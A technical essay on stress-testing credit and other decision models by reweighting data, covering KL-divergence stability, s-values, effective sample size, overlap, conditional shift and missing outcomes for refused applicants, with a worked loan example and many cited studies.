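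The measure correctly identified the model to avoid, but a random guess among the three models would have done so a third of the time. It also rated logistic regression well above the random forest, although the two performed about equally well in later years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that this choice of variables made the test too conservative, and the current version of their paper lists a different set first. Both sets include home visits, and an analyst who left that variable out might have missed the problem. The paper gives no rule for choosing the variables.

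Their other experiment compared three ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue, where delays become more costly the longer they last. A neural network had the lowest average cost, 1,862, compared with 1,929 for a simple priority rule and 2,346 for serving jobs in order of arrival. With a cost limit of 3,721, about twice the network's average, the priority rule was the most stable, at 0.212, followed by the network at 0.157 and order of arrival at 0.039. The priority rule also performed better than the network when the team simulated changes such as a sudden rise in arrivals. But Namkoong and colleagues call the measure "no panacea", because it may give little information about shifts unlike the worst one.

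The ranking of policies by stability can change with the cost limit, just as the ranking by worst loss within a KL radius changes with the radius, because each measure is the inverse of the other. At a limit of 1,929, the simple rule has zero stability because its average cost already equals the limit, while the network still has some margin. They also argue that stability separates the policies better because the worst-loss ranking changes, but the stability ranking looks constant only because the team plotted limits between 3,000 and 4,000. For the same reason, a lender should check several limits before ranking its models.

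### Reversing a statistical finding

The same calculation can test a research finding. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) look for the smallest shift that brings an estimate to zero, where its sign could change. The s-value is exp(−KL divergence) for that shift. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. For the average of a quantity Z, it equals the minimum over ξ of the average of exp(ξZ), where ξ may be negative. If Z is the lender's loss minus 20%, the s-value is 0.71 when only the debt bands shift and 0.97 when any record can change weight.

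Gupta and Rothenhäusler demonstrate the s-value on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that statisticians use to show the value of plotting data. A straight line fitted to each dataset has a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002. In the first dataset, the points scatter around a line, and the s-value is 0.47 when any shift is allowed but 0 when only the horizontal variable may shift. In the second, the points follow a curve, so giving more weight to the points at one end can flatten the fitted line, and both s-values are 0.63.

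The fourth dataset shows a weakness of reweighting. Its s-value is 0, the most stable result possible, yet ten of its eleven points have the same horizontal value, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. Reweighting can't reveal this fragility because the data contain no other points at that end of the horizontal range to give more weight to.

The s-value can also show which facts to collect about a new population. A 1970s US employment programme with 722 participants raised average earnings by an estimated $820. Gupta and Rothenhäusler found this estimate most sensitive to shifts in age, education and previous earnings. A city considering the programme could therefore start by finding the averages of those three variables among its own job seekers, then reweight the original data to match. The estimated effect could realistically change sign, since the estimates in two separate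 parts of the data were +$1,637 and −$848, each with an uncertainty of about $660.

### Moving records as well as reweighting them

A model can withstand any plausible change in the mix of cases and still fail when someone enters the data slightly wrong. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, measure both dangers together by letting the search change records' values as well as their weights. In the version based on KL divergence, the size of a shift is

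θ₁ × weighted average squared distance moved + θ₂ × KL divergence.

The analyst sets two penalties, θ₁ for changing a record's values and θ₂ for changing its weight. If θ₁ is infinite, no record can move and the measure reduces to ordinary stability. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights stay equal and only the values change. If both are finite, each record moves to the point that maximises h × loss − θ₁ × squared distance, and gets a weight proportional to exp(M/θ₂), where M is that maximum. The multiplier h rises until the average loss reaches the limit.

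One of their examples has 200 points in two classes and a classifier with a 1% error rate. For reweighting alone to raise the error rate to 30%, the two misclassified points must together carry 30% of the total weight. If points can also move, the search pushes some points near the classifier's boundary across it, so the result depends less on those two.

In an experiment with real data, the team trained models on 2,000 people to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, and evaluated them on another 2,000. For each input, they looked for the smallest shift that would raise the error rate to 40%. The indicator for "American Indian" was among the five inputs to which a small neural network with 82% accuracy was most sensitive. The team then checked accuracy by race and found it was only 72% in the racial group where the network did worst. Retraining the network to withstand changes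 in the "American Indian" indicator alone raised this figure more than retraining it to withstand changes in all the racial indicators.

This suggests that the measure can help an analyst find a neglected group, though the direct check of accuracy by race would have found the gap without it. Like PiML's noise test, the method assumes that true outcomes stay the same, which is reasonable for a typing error in someone's income but not if their income really falls. The distance depends on the units of each input, so the result depends on how the analyst scales the inputs as well as on θ₁ and θ₂.

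### Reverse stress testing in insurance and finance

Risk managers use "reverse stress testing" to start from a bad outcome and work back to its likely causes. Pesenti does this with the Wasserstein-based reweighting, for models that combine many uncertain inputs, such as the sizes of different insurance claims, into one total. The manager sets a stress on the total, such as a 10% rise in the average of its worst losses, and reweights the simulated scenarios to match. The inputs whose distributions change most under the new weights are most closely associated with the bad outcome. Pesenti and co-authors published an earlier version, based on KL divergence, in 2019. The free R package SWIM carries out the calculation. For a decision model, the total corresponds to the loss and the inputs to the applicants' characteristics. In the lender's band-only solution, the mean debt band rises from 0.7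 to 1.34.

Stability also has a meaning in large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how quickly the chance of a rare event shrinks as the sample grows. If m new cases come from an unchanged population, the probability that their average loss reaches the limit by chance is at most exp(−m × stability), using the stability that lets any record change weight. For 100 applicants and a limit of 20%, this bound is exp(−3.4), or about 3%.

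*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, June 2026) uses the same theory to decide which scenarios are plausible. When a very large loss happens, one or a few combinations of causes are usually far more likely than the rest. Deo counts a scenario as plausible if it lies near one of these combinations. To produce new scenarios, Deo multiplies the largest risk factor in each observed scenario by a chosen number, and the others by less. With a multiplier of 2, for example, risk factors of 9 and 2 become 18 and about 2.8.

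Unlike reweighting, this method can produce scenarios that aren't in the data. In tests on two simulated financial networks, it recovered the pattern of large losses even where competing methods produced no sufficiently severe scenarios. But it requires a formula for the loss in a scenario that has never happened, which a bank has for its portfolio but a lender doesn't have for an invented applicant.

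### Judging whether a shift is large

A stability of 0.336 is unlikely to help a credit manager make a decision. In the first version of their paper, Namkoong and colleagues write that people are "typically unable to reason on the scale of distribution shifts", and give this as a reason to fix the loss level instead of the shift. But the resulting stability value is still on that scale. This matters little for ranking models, but a lot if the lender has to decide whether a single model is safe enough to use.

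Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6, equivalent to a KL divergence below 0.51, as a warning. By this rule, the lender's model is unstable whether or not outcomes can change. But they base the cutoff on their own experience and say that a threshold should generally depend on how much populations differ between the settings.

A lender can estimate this from its own history. Suppose that in the last recession the shares of its three debt bands went from 55%, 28% and 17% to 45%, 31% and 24%. The KL divergence of that change is 0.024, about a fourteenth of the breaking shift's 0.336. The difference is smaller in percentage points, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Band 2 gained 7 points in the recession and would have to gain 37, about five times as many, to break the model.

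If past shifts were smaller than the stability, another shift of that size in the mix of debts can't raise the error rate to 20%, provided the estimated error rates are right and stay the same within each band. If past shifts were larger, the model may still be safe, because those shifts may have brought in applicants for whom it makes few errors.

The stability and the historical shift must also be measured over the same variables. Adding variables can only increase the divergence between two years, so a lender that compares a stability computed from bands alone with a historical shift in fifty inputs will overestimate the risk. The lender can instead predict a loss for every applicant in both years and compare only the distributions of predicted loss. A shift can break the model only if it changes this distribution by at least the stability.

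The lender can also describe the population in which the model fails. In the band-only solution, 57% of applicants are in the highest debt band, up from 20%, and the model approves 44% of applicants instead of 67%. A credit manager can judge whether a recession or a new advertising campaign might produce such a population. Breaking populations other than the closest one are also worth describing. For example, if all the newcomers to band 2 replaced people from band 0, the error rate would reach 20% with 55% of applicants in band 2, at a divergence of 0.37.

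## What a stress costs in computing and in data

Advocates of reweighting say it takes little computing time even for models with thousands of inputs, which is true for stresses on one variable at a time. But a stress also reduces the effective sample size. When a few records carry most of the weight, the new error rate depends on fewer people than the size of the file suggests, and more computing power doesn't fix that.

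### Computing time

Finding the weights for one stress takes several passes through the n records, so stressing each of p variables in turn takes time proportional to n × p. The model does not have to be run again, whereas partial dependence plots for 1,000 variables, with 21 levels each, would need 210 million new predictions on a file of 10,000 records.

Bachoc and colleagues in Toulouse published two sets of timings on synthetic data, both for 21 stress levels per variable. The faster set is in their 2020 slides and the slower one is in their paper. For the slower set, they used an ordinary laptop without parallel computing.

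| Variables | Records | Slides | Paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.46 s | 0.76 s |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.28 s | 7.79 s |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 38.5 s | 82.5 s |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.93 s | 7.93 s |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 12.3 s | 86.0 s |

The third row covers 21,000 separate stresses, so each took between two and four milliseconds. The paper's timings grow roughly in proportion to n × p. In the slides, 100 times as many records took only 27 times as long, probably because part of the time is fixed overhead.

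Stressing variables in combination takes much longer. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Even if each combination took no longer to test than a single variable, testing every pair at the speed given in the slides would take more than five hours, and testing every triple would take about 74 days.

On the handwritten digits, the group stressed all 784 pixels in about 9 seconds, using three stress levels instead of 21. Averaging LIME explanations over every test image of a 7 took about 7 hours, and SHAP took about 10. The test set has about a thousand 7s, so each explanation took around half a minute. But LIME and SHAP serve a different aim. They explain one image at a time, which reweighting can't do. *Explaining machine learning models using entropic variable projection* (2018), a revised version of the paper, calls the two aims complementary.

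### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample. For weights λ that average 1, the usual formula is

effective sample size = n² / Σ λᵢ².

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single record has all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) connects this formula to the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far apart two populations are. This divergence equals the average squared weight minus 1.

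In the loan data, the tilt of ln 2 gives applicants in bands 0, 1 and 2 weights of 0.53, 1.05 and 2.11. Their squares add up to 50 × 0.277 + 30 × 1.108 + 20 × 4.432 = 135.7, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 135.7, or 74. A tilt of ln 10, where each step up in debt multiplies the weight by ten, reduces the effective sample size to 27.

| Tilt | Shares of bands 0, 1, 2 | Effective sample size | Error rate | 95% interval | Records needed for ±3 points |
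| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50%, 30%, 20% | 100 | 11% | 5% to 17% | 420 |
| ln 2 | 26%, 32%, 42% | 74 | 16.8% | 7% to 26% | 1,030 |
| ln 10 | 2%, 13%, 85% | 27 | 26.9% | 10% to 44% | 3,290 |

The intervals are approximate. They extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, where

standard error = (1/n) × √[ Σ λᵢ² (lossᵢ − m)² ]

and m is the stressed error rate. This follows from a variance formula that Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives for weighted proportions. Using the ordinary formula for a proportion with 74 records would give 8% to 25%, which is slightly too narrow. The model makes most of its mistakes in band 2, where the weights are largest, and the effective sample size takes no account of where the mistakes are.

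The tilt of ln 2 increases the estimate by 5.8 points, with an interval from about 1 to 11 points. This interval excludes zero even though the first two intervals overlap, because both estimates use the same 100 people and part of the sampling error cancels out.

These calculations treat the weights as known, though the analyst estimates them from the same records. The analyst can account for this by drawing many new samples from the file, with replacement, and recomputing the tilt in each. Pournaderi proves that this procedure gives the right uncertainty for weights from a model with a few parameters, and that keeping the weights fixed does not. Recomputing the weights can make the estimate more precise than using the true weights would. For the tilt of ln 2, the interval narrows slightly, to 8% to 26%.

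An analyst can also plan without knowing where the mistakes are. For any loss between 0 and 1, a bound in Sanz-Alonso and Wang implies a root-mean-square error of at most 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. With 400 effective records, that limit is 5 percentage points.

### The exponential rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, approach the cost through KL divergence. Importance sampling means estimating averages for one population from a weighted sample of another, which is what a reweighting test does. They prove that the sample needs roughly

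exp(KL divergence)

records. With far more than this the estimate is probably close, and with far fewer it can be badly wrong. The result requires that, across the stressed population, the logarithm of the weight stays fairly close to its average, which is the KL divergence itself.

For the loans, the rule gives 1.2 records at a tilt of ln 2 and 2.9 at ln 10. This is only the rough number of records at which reweighting starts to work, and a useful estimate needs many times more. The rule becomes informative when the populations are far apart, since a divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 records.

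### Shifting many variables at once

Suppose a model has d independent inputs, each normally distributed, and the analyst raises the mean of every one by one standard deviation. Each shift adds ½ to the KL divergence, for a total of d/2, and multiplies the effective sample size by exp(−1), or 0.37, leaving a fraction exp(−d). For a file of 100,000 records:

| Variables shifted | KL divergence | Effective sample size | Records divided by exp(KL) |
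| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 36,800 | 60,700 |
| 2 | 1 | 13,500 | 36,800 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 670 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 670 |

Shifting ten variables upward by one standard deviation each reduces 100,000 records to an effective sample size of about five. No single shift is extreme, but few people in the original data are one standard deviation above average on all ten at once.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, suggests the last column as an alternative effective sample size. The two measures average the weights differently. Dividing n by the usual effective sample size gives the arithmetic mean weight of a person in the stressed population. The exponential of the KL divergence is the geometric mean of the same weights, which is much less sensitive to a few huge values. With ten shifted variables, the arithmetic mean is 22,026 and the geometric mean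 is 148.

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the usual measure, which depends on the variance of the weights, often greatly overstates how much data is needed. One of their examples is equivalent to 100 independent yes-or-no inputs, with the chance of a yes rising from 50% to 70% for each. The exponential rule gives about 3,700 records, and a rule based on variance gives 2.8 million. The smaller figure is rough, because the logarithm of the weight typically varies by about 3.9, which is a factor of nearly 50 in either direction. The two measures don't always disagree this much. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) found that both gave the same growth rates for the number of samples needed to simulate increasingly rare events.

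The weights in a file may also understate the problem. In the ten-variable example, the average squared weight depends mainly on people so unusual that fewer than one record in a billion would describe one. A file of 100,000 records almost certainly has none, and if the analyst gave its records their true weights and applied the formula, the result would usually be nearer 100 than 5. Sanz-Alonso's figures show the same effect for a single variable shifted by 3.5 standard deviations. A simulation with 100 million draws put the variance-based requirement at about 10,000 records, but the exact formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang gives about 170,000.

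Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that one common check, estimating the variance from the sample and stopping when it looks small, is unreliable for this reason. Their proof does not cover versions that rescale the weights, as the test here does. They recommend checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest 1% as a possible limit. In the ten-variable example, the top record typically carries several percent of the total weight, so this check would give a warning. But if half of the new population belongs to a type that the sample happens to have missed, the remaining weights will be perfectly even and the check will give no warning.

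### One variable among thousands

Even so, the Toulouse group's usual test is still practical. If the analyst raises the mean of one normal variable by one standard deviation, the effective sample size is 37% of the original, whether the model has ten inputs or ten thousand, because the weights depend only on the stressed variable. Sanz-Alonso makes the general point that reweighting works less well in high dimensions only because populations tend to be further apart there, though they don't have to be.

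Correlations also affect the resources needed to stress several variables. These figures, calculated with the formula from Sanz-Alonso and Wang, are for ten normal variables with the same correlation between every pair.

| Stress, in standard deviations | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise one mean by 1, let the rest follow | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Raise all ten means by 1 | 0.005% | 16% | 33% |
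| Raise one mean by 1, hold the other nine | 37% | 16% | 0.012% |

Raising ten strongly correlated variables together reduces the effective sample size little more than raising one, because people who are high on one are usually high on all of them. Raising one while holding the means of the other nine fixed reduces it far more, leaving 12 effective records out of 100,000 when the correlation is 0.9. An analyst who fixes many other averages to isolate the effect of debt, as a way around the problem with response curves, may therefore have too little data left.

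Reweighting on even one variable can leave almost no effective sample if extreme values are common enough. Suppose debts follow an exponential distribution and the analyst reweights them to multiply their mean by k. The effective sample is then a fraction k(2 − k) of the original, which is 75% when the mean rises by 50% and 19% when it rises by 90%. The fraction reaches zero when the mean doubles. Real debts have an upper limit, so the fraction is never exactly zero in practice, but the estimate will depend on a handful of the largest debts.

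Pournaderi shows that the error of a weighted proportion shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if and only if the chi-square divergence is finite, regardless of the largest possible weight. If the mean debt triples, the divergence is infinite and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/∛n, provided that the losses of the most indebted people follow a stable pattern. Halving the error then takes eight times as many records instead of four times as many.

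### Estimating a whole population or one error rate

Bachoc and colleagues prove a convergence rate that seems to contradict the claim that the method works with many variables. It concerns the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted sample and the true stressed population. For bounded data with p inputs, this distance shrinks at the rate

n^(−1/(p + 2)),

where the extra 2 stands for the prediction and the true outcome. With the 14 inputs of Adult Income, halving the distance would take 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many records.

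An analyst rarely needs the whole population, though. A small Wasserstein distance guarantees accurate averages for all functions that change gradually with the data, and the proof shows that requiring this for all of them at once causes the slow rate. The error in the tilt's strength shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does ordinary sampling error in a single chosen average, such as the error rate. The original, unweighted data approach their own population just as slowly as the reweighted data do, so reweighting isn't the cause of the slow rate.

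The analyst can estimate one error rate from a sample far too small to describe the joint distribution of 14 variables. The guarantee covers only a fixed stress and an error rate chosen in advance. Worst-case methods that search over many groups need their own error bounds.

### Overlap between two populations

Sometimes the analyst has a second file, such as applications from a new region, and wants to weight the old records to match it on every input. This requires overlap, meaning that every type of person in the new population also occurs in the old one. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this assumption becomes very demanding when there are many variables. The paper is about comparing treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to old and new applicants.

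The main condition is strict overlap. If the two populations are combined, anyone in the mixture must have at least some probability η (eta) of coming from each population, given all their inputs. If each population makes up half the mixture and η is 0.1, every weight must be between 1/9 and 9.

Each person's inputs must therefore leave real doubt about where they came from, however many inputs there are. But every extra variable can provide another clue, and KL divergence adds up the new information from each. Strict overlap limits this total, so the average contribution per variable must fall towards zero as variables are added. For equal halves, η of 0.1 and uncorrelated variables with a standard deviation of 1, the bound on the average difference in means is 0.27 with 100 variables and 0.027 with 10,000. The means of strongly correlated variables can differ more, because these variables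 repeat much of the same information.

An analyst can test for strict overlap with a classifier that tries to tell the two populations apart. Under strict overlap, no classifier can do this with an accuracy above 1 − η. If one reaches 99%, strict overlap fails for any η above 0.01, and matching on all the inputs will produce extreme weights.

A common response is trimming, which means dropping the people without good counterparts. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this generally changes the question, because the answer now describes only the people who remain. Trimming may also discard most of the data. If the best classifier is 99% accurate, at most 10% of people can meet a requirement of η = 0.1.

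The analyst can instead match on fewer variables. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), which deals with training models, leaving out a relevant shift causes bias, and weighting for an irrelevant one makes the results less reliable. For a loan model, the analyst can safely leave out a variable that adds no information about the loss once the others are known, but identifying such variables also takes data.

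### Limiting extreme weights

The analyst can also cap the weights at, say, 1,000 and rescale the rest. In the example with ten shifted variables, this raises the effective sample size from about 5 to about 330, but it also removes 19% of the total weight, all of it from the people most typical of the stress. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bias can't exceed the share removed, so here it could be as large as 19 percentage points. A larger sample won't reduce this bias unless the analyst also raises the cap.

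A gentler method raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which brings large and small weights closer together. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the power as setting a trade-off between correcting for the shift and keeping the variance down. The best value depends on the severity of the shift, the noise in the data and other things the analyst doesn't know.

With exponential tilting, this method is the same as choosing a milder stress. For example, taking square roots of the weights at a tilt of ln 10 halves the tilt.

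| | Full weights | Square roots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean debt band | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| Effective sample size | 27 | 51 |
| Error rate | 26.9% | 20.7% |

The 20.7% estimate is valid for a population with a mean band of 1.43, but it is 6.2 points lower than the full weights give for a mean band of 1.83. A lender that flattens its weights should therefore report the stress it actually tested. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) sets a minimum effective sample size and adjusts the weights to meet it. The lender could do the same with a minimum of 50, which would mean stopping at a mean band of about 1.43.

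A high effective sample size doesn't show that the weights are right. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) shows this in simulated medical trials whose patients differ from the people doctors will treat. As the two groups grew further apart, the effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 for one set of weights, but only from 899 to 644 for a second set, which came from a logistic model that failed to detect the shift. The second set's bias was four to seven times larger, and the share of its confidence intervals that contained the true effect fell to about 58%.

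## When a reweighted sample is a realistic scenario

An effective sample size shows how precise a stressed error rate is, but not whether the stressed population could exist. The claim that reweighting tests only realistic scenarios is easier to defend for individual records than for the reweighted population.

### The case for realism

Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and pays 600 towards debts, and the lender's file also lists a debt-to-income ratio of 20%. If a test raises the payment to 1,500 and changes nothing else, the file still lists 20% when the ratio should be 50%. The model will score this record, but no such applicant can exist. Reweighting avoids this problem because it leaves each record and its outcome unchanged. The records therefore stay consistent even with relationships between inputs that nobody has written down.

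Bachoc and colleagues go further and call their stressed variables plausible because the new distribution is as close as possible to the old one. But a close population made of real people can still be odd. Suppose 12 of the lender's 20 applicants in band 2 work at the same factory and no other applicants do. At a mean debt band of 1.158, each of them has a weight of 2.11, so they make up 25% of the stressed population instead of 12%. A national recession would be unlikely to cause that change. Searches for the worst case can produce even stranger populations, such as the simulated hospital that tested all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

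### Cases outside the data

No mix of the lender's three debt bands can raise its error rate above 30%, but new applicants from outside those bands could.

Suppose the lender expands into a poorer region, and 10% of its applicants now fall in band 3, where it had no applicants before and the model is wrong half the time. If the other 90% resemble the original applicants, the error rate is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 50% = 14.9%. An analyst who groups the new applicants under "band 2 or higher" will forecast 12.9%. The software will not give a warning, because the observed data can be reweighted to match that group's new share.

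Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department data, which can't reliably show how a model would perform in an intensive care unit because some events happen only in intensive care. An analyst can give the sickest emergency patients more weight, but this doesn't add the missing events to the data.

Gaps in combinations of values are harder to notice. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so a file of 10,000 applicants contains fewer than 1% of them. The missing combinations do no harm if the model performs about as well on them as on similar ones in the file, but nobody can check that from the file alone. A lender that has application forms from the new region can at least count how many are unlike any in its records.

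### When outcomes change along with the mix

Suppose a recession raises the mean debt band from 0.7 to 1.158 and also makes repayment harder to predict, so that the model's error rate in band 2 rises from 30% to 40%. With the stressed shares from the exponential tilt, the true error rate is

0.263 × 4% + 0.316 × 10% + 0.421 × 40% = 21.1%.

Reweighting gives 16.8% because it still uses 30% for band 2, so it misses 4.2 points of a 10.1-point rise. In the original population, the same deterioration in band 2 would have added only 2 points. The forecast error is therefore largest when a group grows and becomes harder to judge at the same time, a combination a lender might expect in a recession.

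Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, found both kinds of change in American mortgages. They trained one model on loans from the second quarter of 2006 and another on loans from the same quarter of 2010, after the financial crisis. The data came from Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. Lenders had become stricter, so the low-score borrowers who still got loans were safer in other respects.

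The 2006 model took those other respects into account and predicted a default rate of 2.4% for the 2010 group. This prediction resembles a reweighted estimate, because it applies the old default rates to the new mix of borrowers. The change in mix explains nearly all of the fall, but the prediction is about 0.4 points too low. For the same inputs, people with low scores had apparently become slightly worse risks, though anyone who looked only at the raw rates would have concluded that they had become better ones.

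A gap of 0.4 points suggests that a forecast from the mix alone can come close. But the 2010 loans were an easy test, because they had passed strict screening and the worst of the crisis was over. Lesnik and Schäfer also give no margin of error for these rates, so some of the gap may be ordinary prediction error.

A lender can't forecast a conditional shift from its old records, but it can work out how large a shift it could tolerate. If its limit is a 20% error rate and the mean band rises to 1.158, the error rate in band 2 can rise to 37.5% before the model exceeds that limit. A credit manager may be able to judge whether a recession would push it higher than that. The lender can measure the shift only after it has made loans to the new population and seen the outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a way to divide a drop in performance between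 changed inputs and changed outcomes by comparing error rates for inputs that occur in both populations.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The error rate in band 2 can rise from 30% to 40% without any applicant becoming harder to judge. Suppose half of the band have permanent jobs and the model is wrong about 10% of them, while the other half have temporary jobs and the model is wrong about 50%, for an average of 30%. If temporary workers make up three quarters of the band in a recession, the average rises to 40%, although the error rate in each group stays the same. A lender that records job type can reweight on both band and job type and get the correct 21.1%, but for a lender that doesn't record it, the same event is a conditional shift.

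Lenders should expect this problem because credit models use tabular data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), conditional shifts are prevalent in such data because of missing variables and hidden common causes. In image recognition, most shifts are in the inputs, since people label the same picture consistently.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested how far recorded variables explain differences between real populations. They used 680 studies at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites, they adjusted one site's results for differences in variables such as age, gender, education, income and political views. They then calculated an interval that should contain the other site's result 95% of the time. One of their two methods,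 entropy balancing, finds its weights by the same kind of exponential tilting as the stress test.

Both methods produced intervals that contained the result less often than they should have, and these intervals sometimes did worse than ones that ignored the differences between sites. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

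They reply that the recorded shift can often bound the unrecorded one. They measure the recorded shift as the difference in the variables' averages, in standard deviations. They measure the unrecorded shift as the difference that remains after adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of whatever the recorded variables don't explain. The unrecorded shift was usually smaller.

This rule isn't much help for the loan model. The stress moves the mean debt band by 0.59 standard deviations, and the part of the loss that debt doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 0.30. Under this rule, the error rate could therefore be up to 17 points above or below the forecast of 16.8%. Jin and colleagues also limit their claim to sites that tried to copy each other and differed by accident. They warn that it may not apply if, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people.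 Many stresses represent such deliberate changes.

Application forms don't record some causes, such as the state of the economy. In a file from a single month, everyone applied under the same national unemployment rate, so there are no high-unemployment records to upweight. Adding the missing economic figures may not be enough. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, trained models on mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from a crisis, with a sevenfold difference in default rates. Adding two public economic indicators as ordinary inputs made the predictions worse. The indicators helped only when they controlled how the model summarised each borrower's history, and they then raised AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.013 in the confirmatory test.

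A lender with records from an earlier recession can give them more weight, but the next recession may differ. During the pandemic, for example, many borrowers could postpone their payments, which distorted the records of who had defaulted. On Fannie Mae loans from 2020 and 2021, Tan's improvement was only a quarter to a third as large as in the financial crisis.

A language model's surroundings can also act as an unrecorded cause. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) studied sets of answers built to include the correct one 90% of the time. After the models saw others unanimously give a wrong answer, the sets included the correct one only 74% of the time. The questions had not changed, so no weights on them could represent this effect.

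### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

So far, the loan example has assumed that the lender knows whether each of the 100 applicants could repay. In practice, it finds out only about the 67 it approved. In band 2 it approved four people, one of whom defaulted, so the default rate in its records is 25%. The true rate among all 20 applicants in the band is 60%, because the model refused most of the people who would have defaulted. If the analyst gives the four approved applicants more weight to represent the whole band, the estimate is still 25%.

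Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with this problem and covariate shift together. They show that the error in a new population equals a weighted average over the records with known outcomes, where each weight is the product of two factors:

Each person's weight is (frequency of the person's inputs in the new population / frequency in the old one) × (1 / chance that someone with those inputs had their outcome recorded).

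If a type of applicant is twice as common in the new population, and the lender approved one in four applicants of that type, each approved one gets a weight of eight (two times four). Ulichney and Coston estimate the first factor, the change in how common each type is, from a sample of the new population's inputs. To test a hypothetical stress, the analyst could replace that estimate with the tilt's weights.

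The result depends on four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded inputs, the chance that an outcome is known doesn't depend on what the outcome is.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so outcomes keep the same probabilities for given inputs.
- Everyone in the old population had at least some minimum chance of having their outcome recorded.
- No type of person is more than a fixed number of times as common in the new population as in the old.

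Nobody can test the first two assumptions from the available data. In lending, the third is often false. If a lender approves everyone above a cut-off score and no one below it, applicants below the cut-off have no chance of having their outcomes recorded, and reweighting cannot make up for those missing outcomes.

The estimator that Ulichney and Coston recommend predicts each person's loss from their inputs, averages the predictions over the new population, and uses the weighted records to correct the result. They tried it on data from US intensive care units, with one hospital as the source and three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity as targets. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the right answer, and their estimator had the least bias for all three targets. A method that corrected only for the difference in patients overestimated the error, and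 the overestimate grew as the recording of outcomes depended more strongly on patients' characteristics.

The improvement in overall accuracy was less clear. At two of the three hospitals, a method that corrected for only one of the problems did about as well, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

They also ran the estimator on real laboratory results, which exist only if a doctor ordered the test. Ignoring the difference between tested and untested patients gave much lower error estimates than the estimator did for a heart-failure marker at two of the hospitals. But nobody can check which estimates were right without results for the untested patients. In further simulations, all of the methods became more biased as the researchers strengthened either a conditional shift or an unrecorded cause of both testing and outcomes.

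A lender can get the missing outcomes by approving some applicants at random, though it will lose money on some of them. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used such data from a micro-lending business to check methods that correct for missing outcomes. They found that testing those methods on previously approved customers gave misleading results. They also note that reweighting approved customers can't represent groups that the lender always refused. It also can't correct for refusals based on information outside the file, such as a court judgment for unpaid debt that led a loan officer to turn someone down.

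Kozodoi and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative. It starts from an assumed probability of default for each refused applicant, repeatedly draws outcomes from these probabilities, and averages the model's performance over the draws. Their results suggest that using this method to set the acceptance rate would raise profits by about 8%. But the method requires some prior knowledge of how refused applicants would have repaid, which is hard for a lender to get if it has never approved applicants like them.

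### Applicants who respond to the model

People may change what they put on the form once they learn how the lender decides. Suppose ten typical applicants from band 2 move some of their debt into a relative's name, so that they appear in band 1, and the model approves all ten. Six of them will default, because 60% of the people in band 2 do. Per 100 applicants, the lender now makes 2 wrong decisions in band 0, 3 among the original members of band 1, 6 among the newcomers and 3 among the ten who stayed in band 2, for an error rate of 14%. An analyst who reweights the old records to the new band shares of 50%, 40% and 10% will forecast that the error rate falls from 11% to 9%, when it has actually risen.

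*Performative Prediction* (2020) formalizes this problem in a credit-scoring example. Each applicant chooses the inputs that maximize their benefit minus the cost of changing those inputs, while the true outcome stays the same. The probability of repayment given the inputs therefore changes, which makes this a conditional shift.

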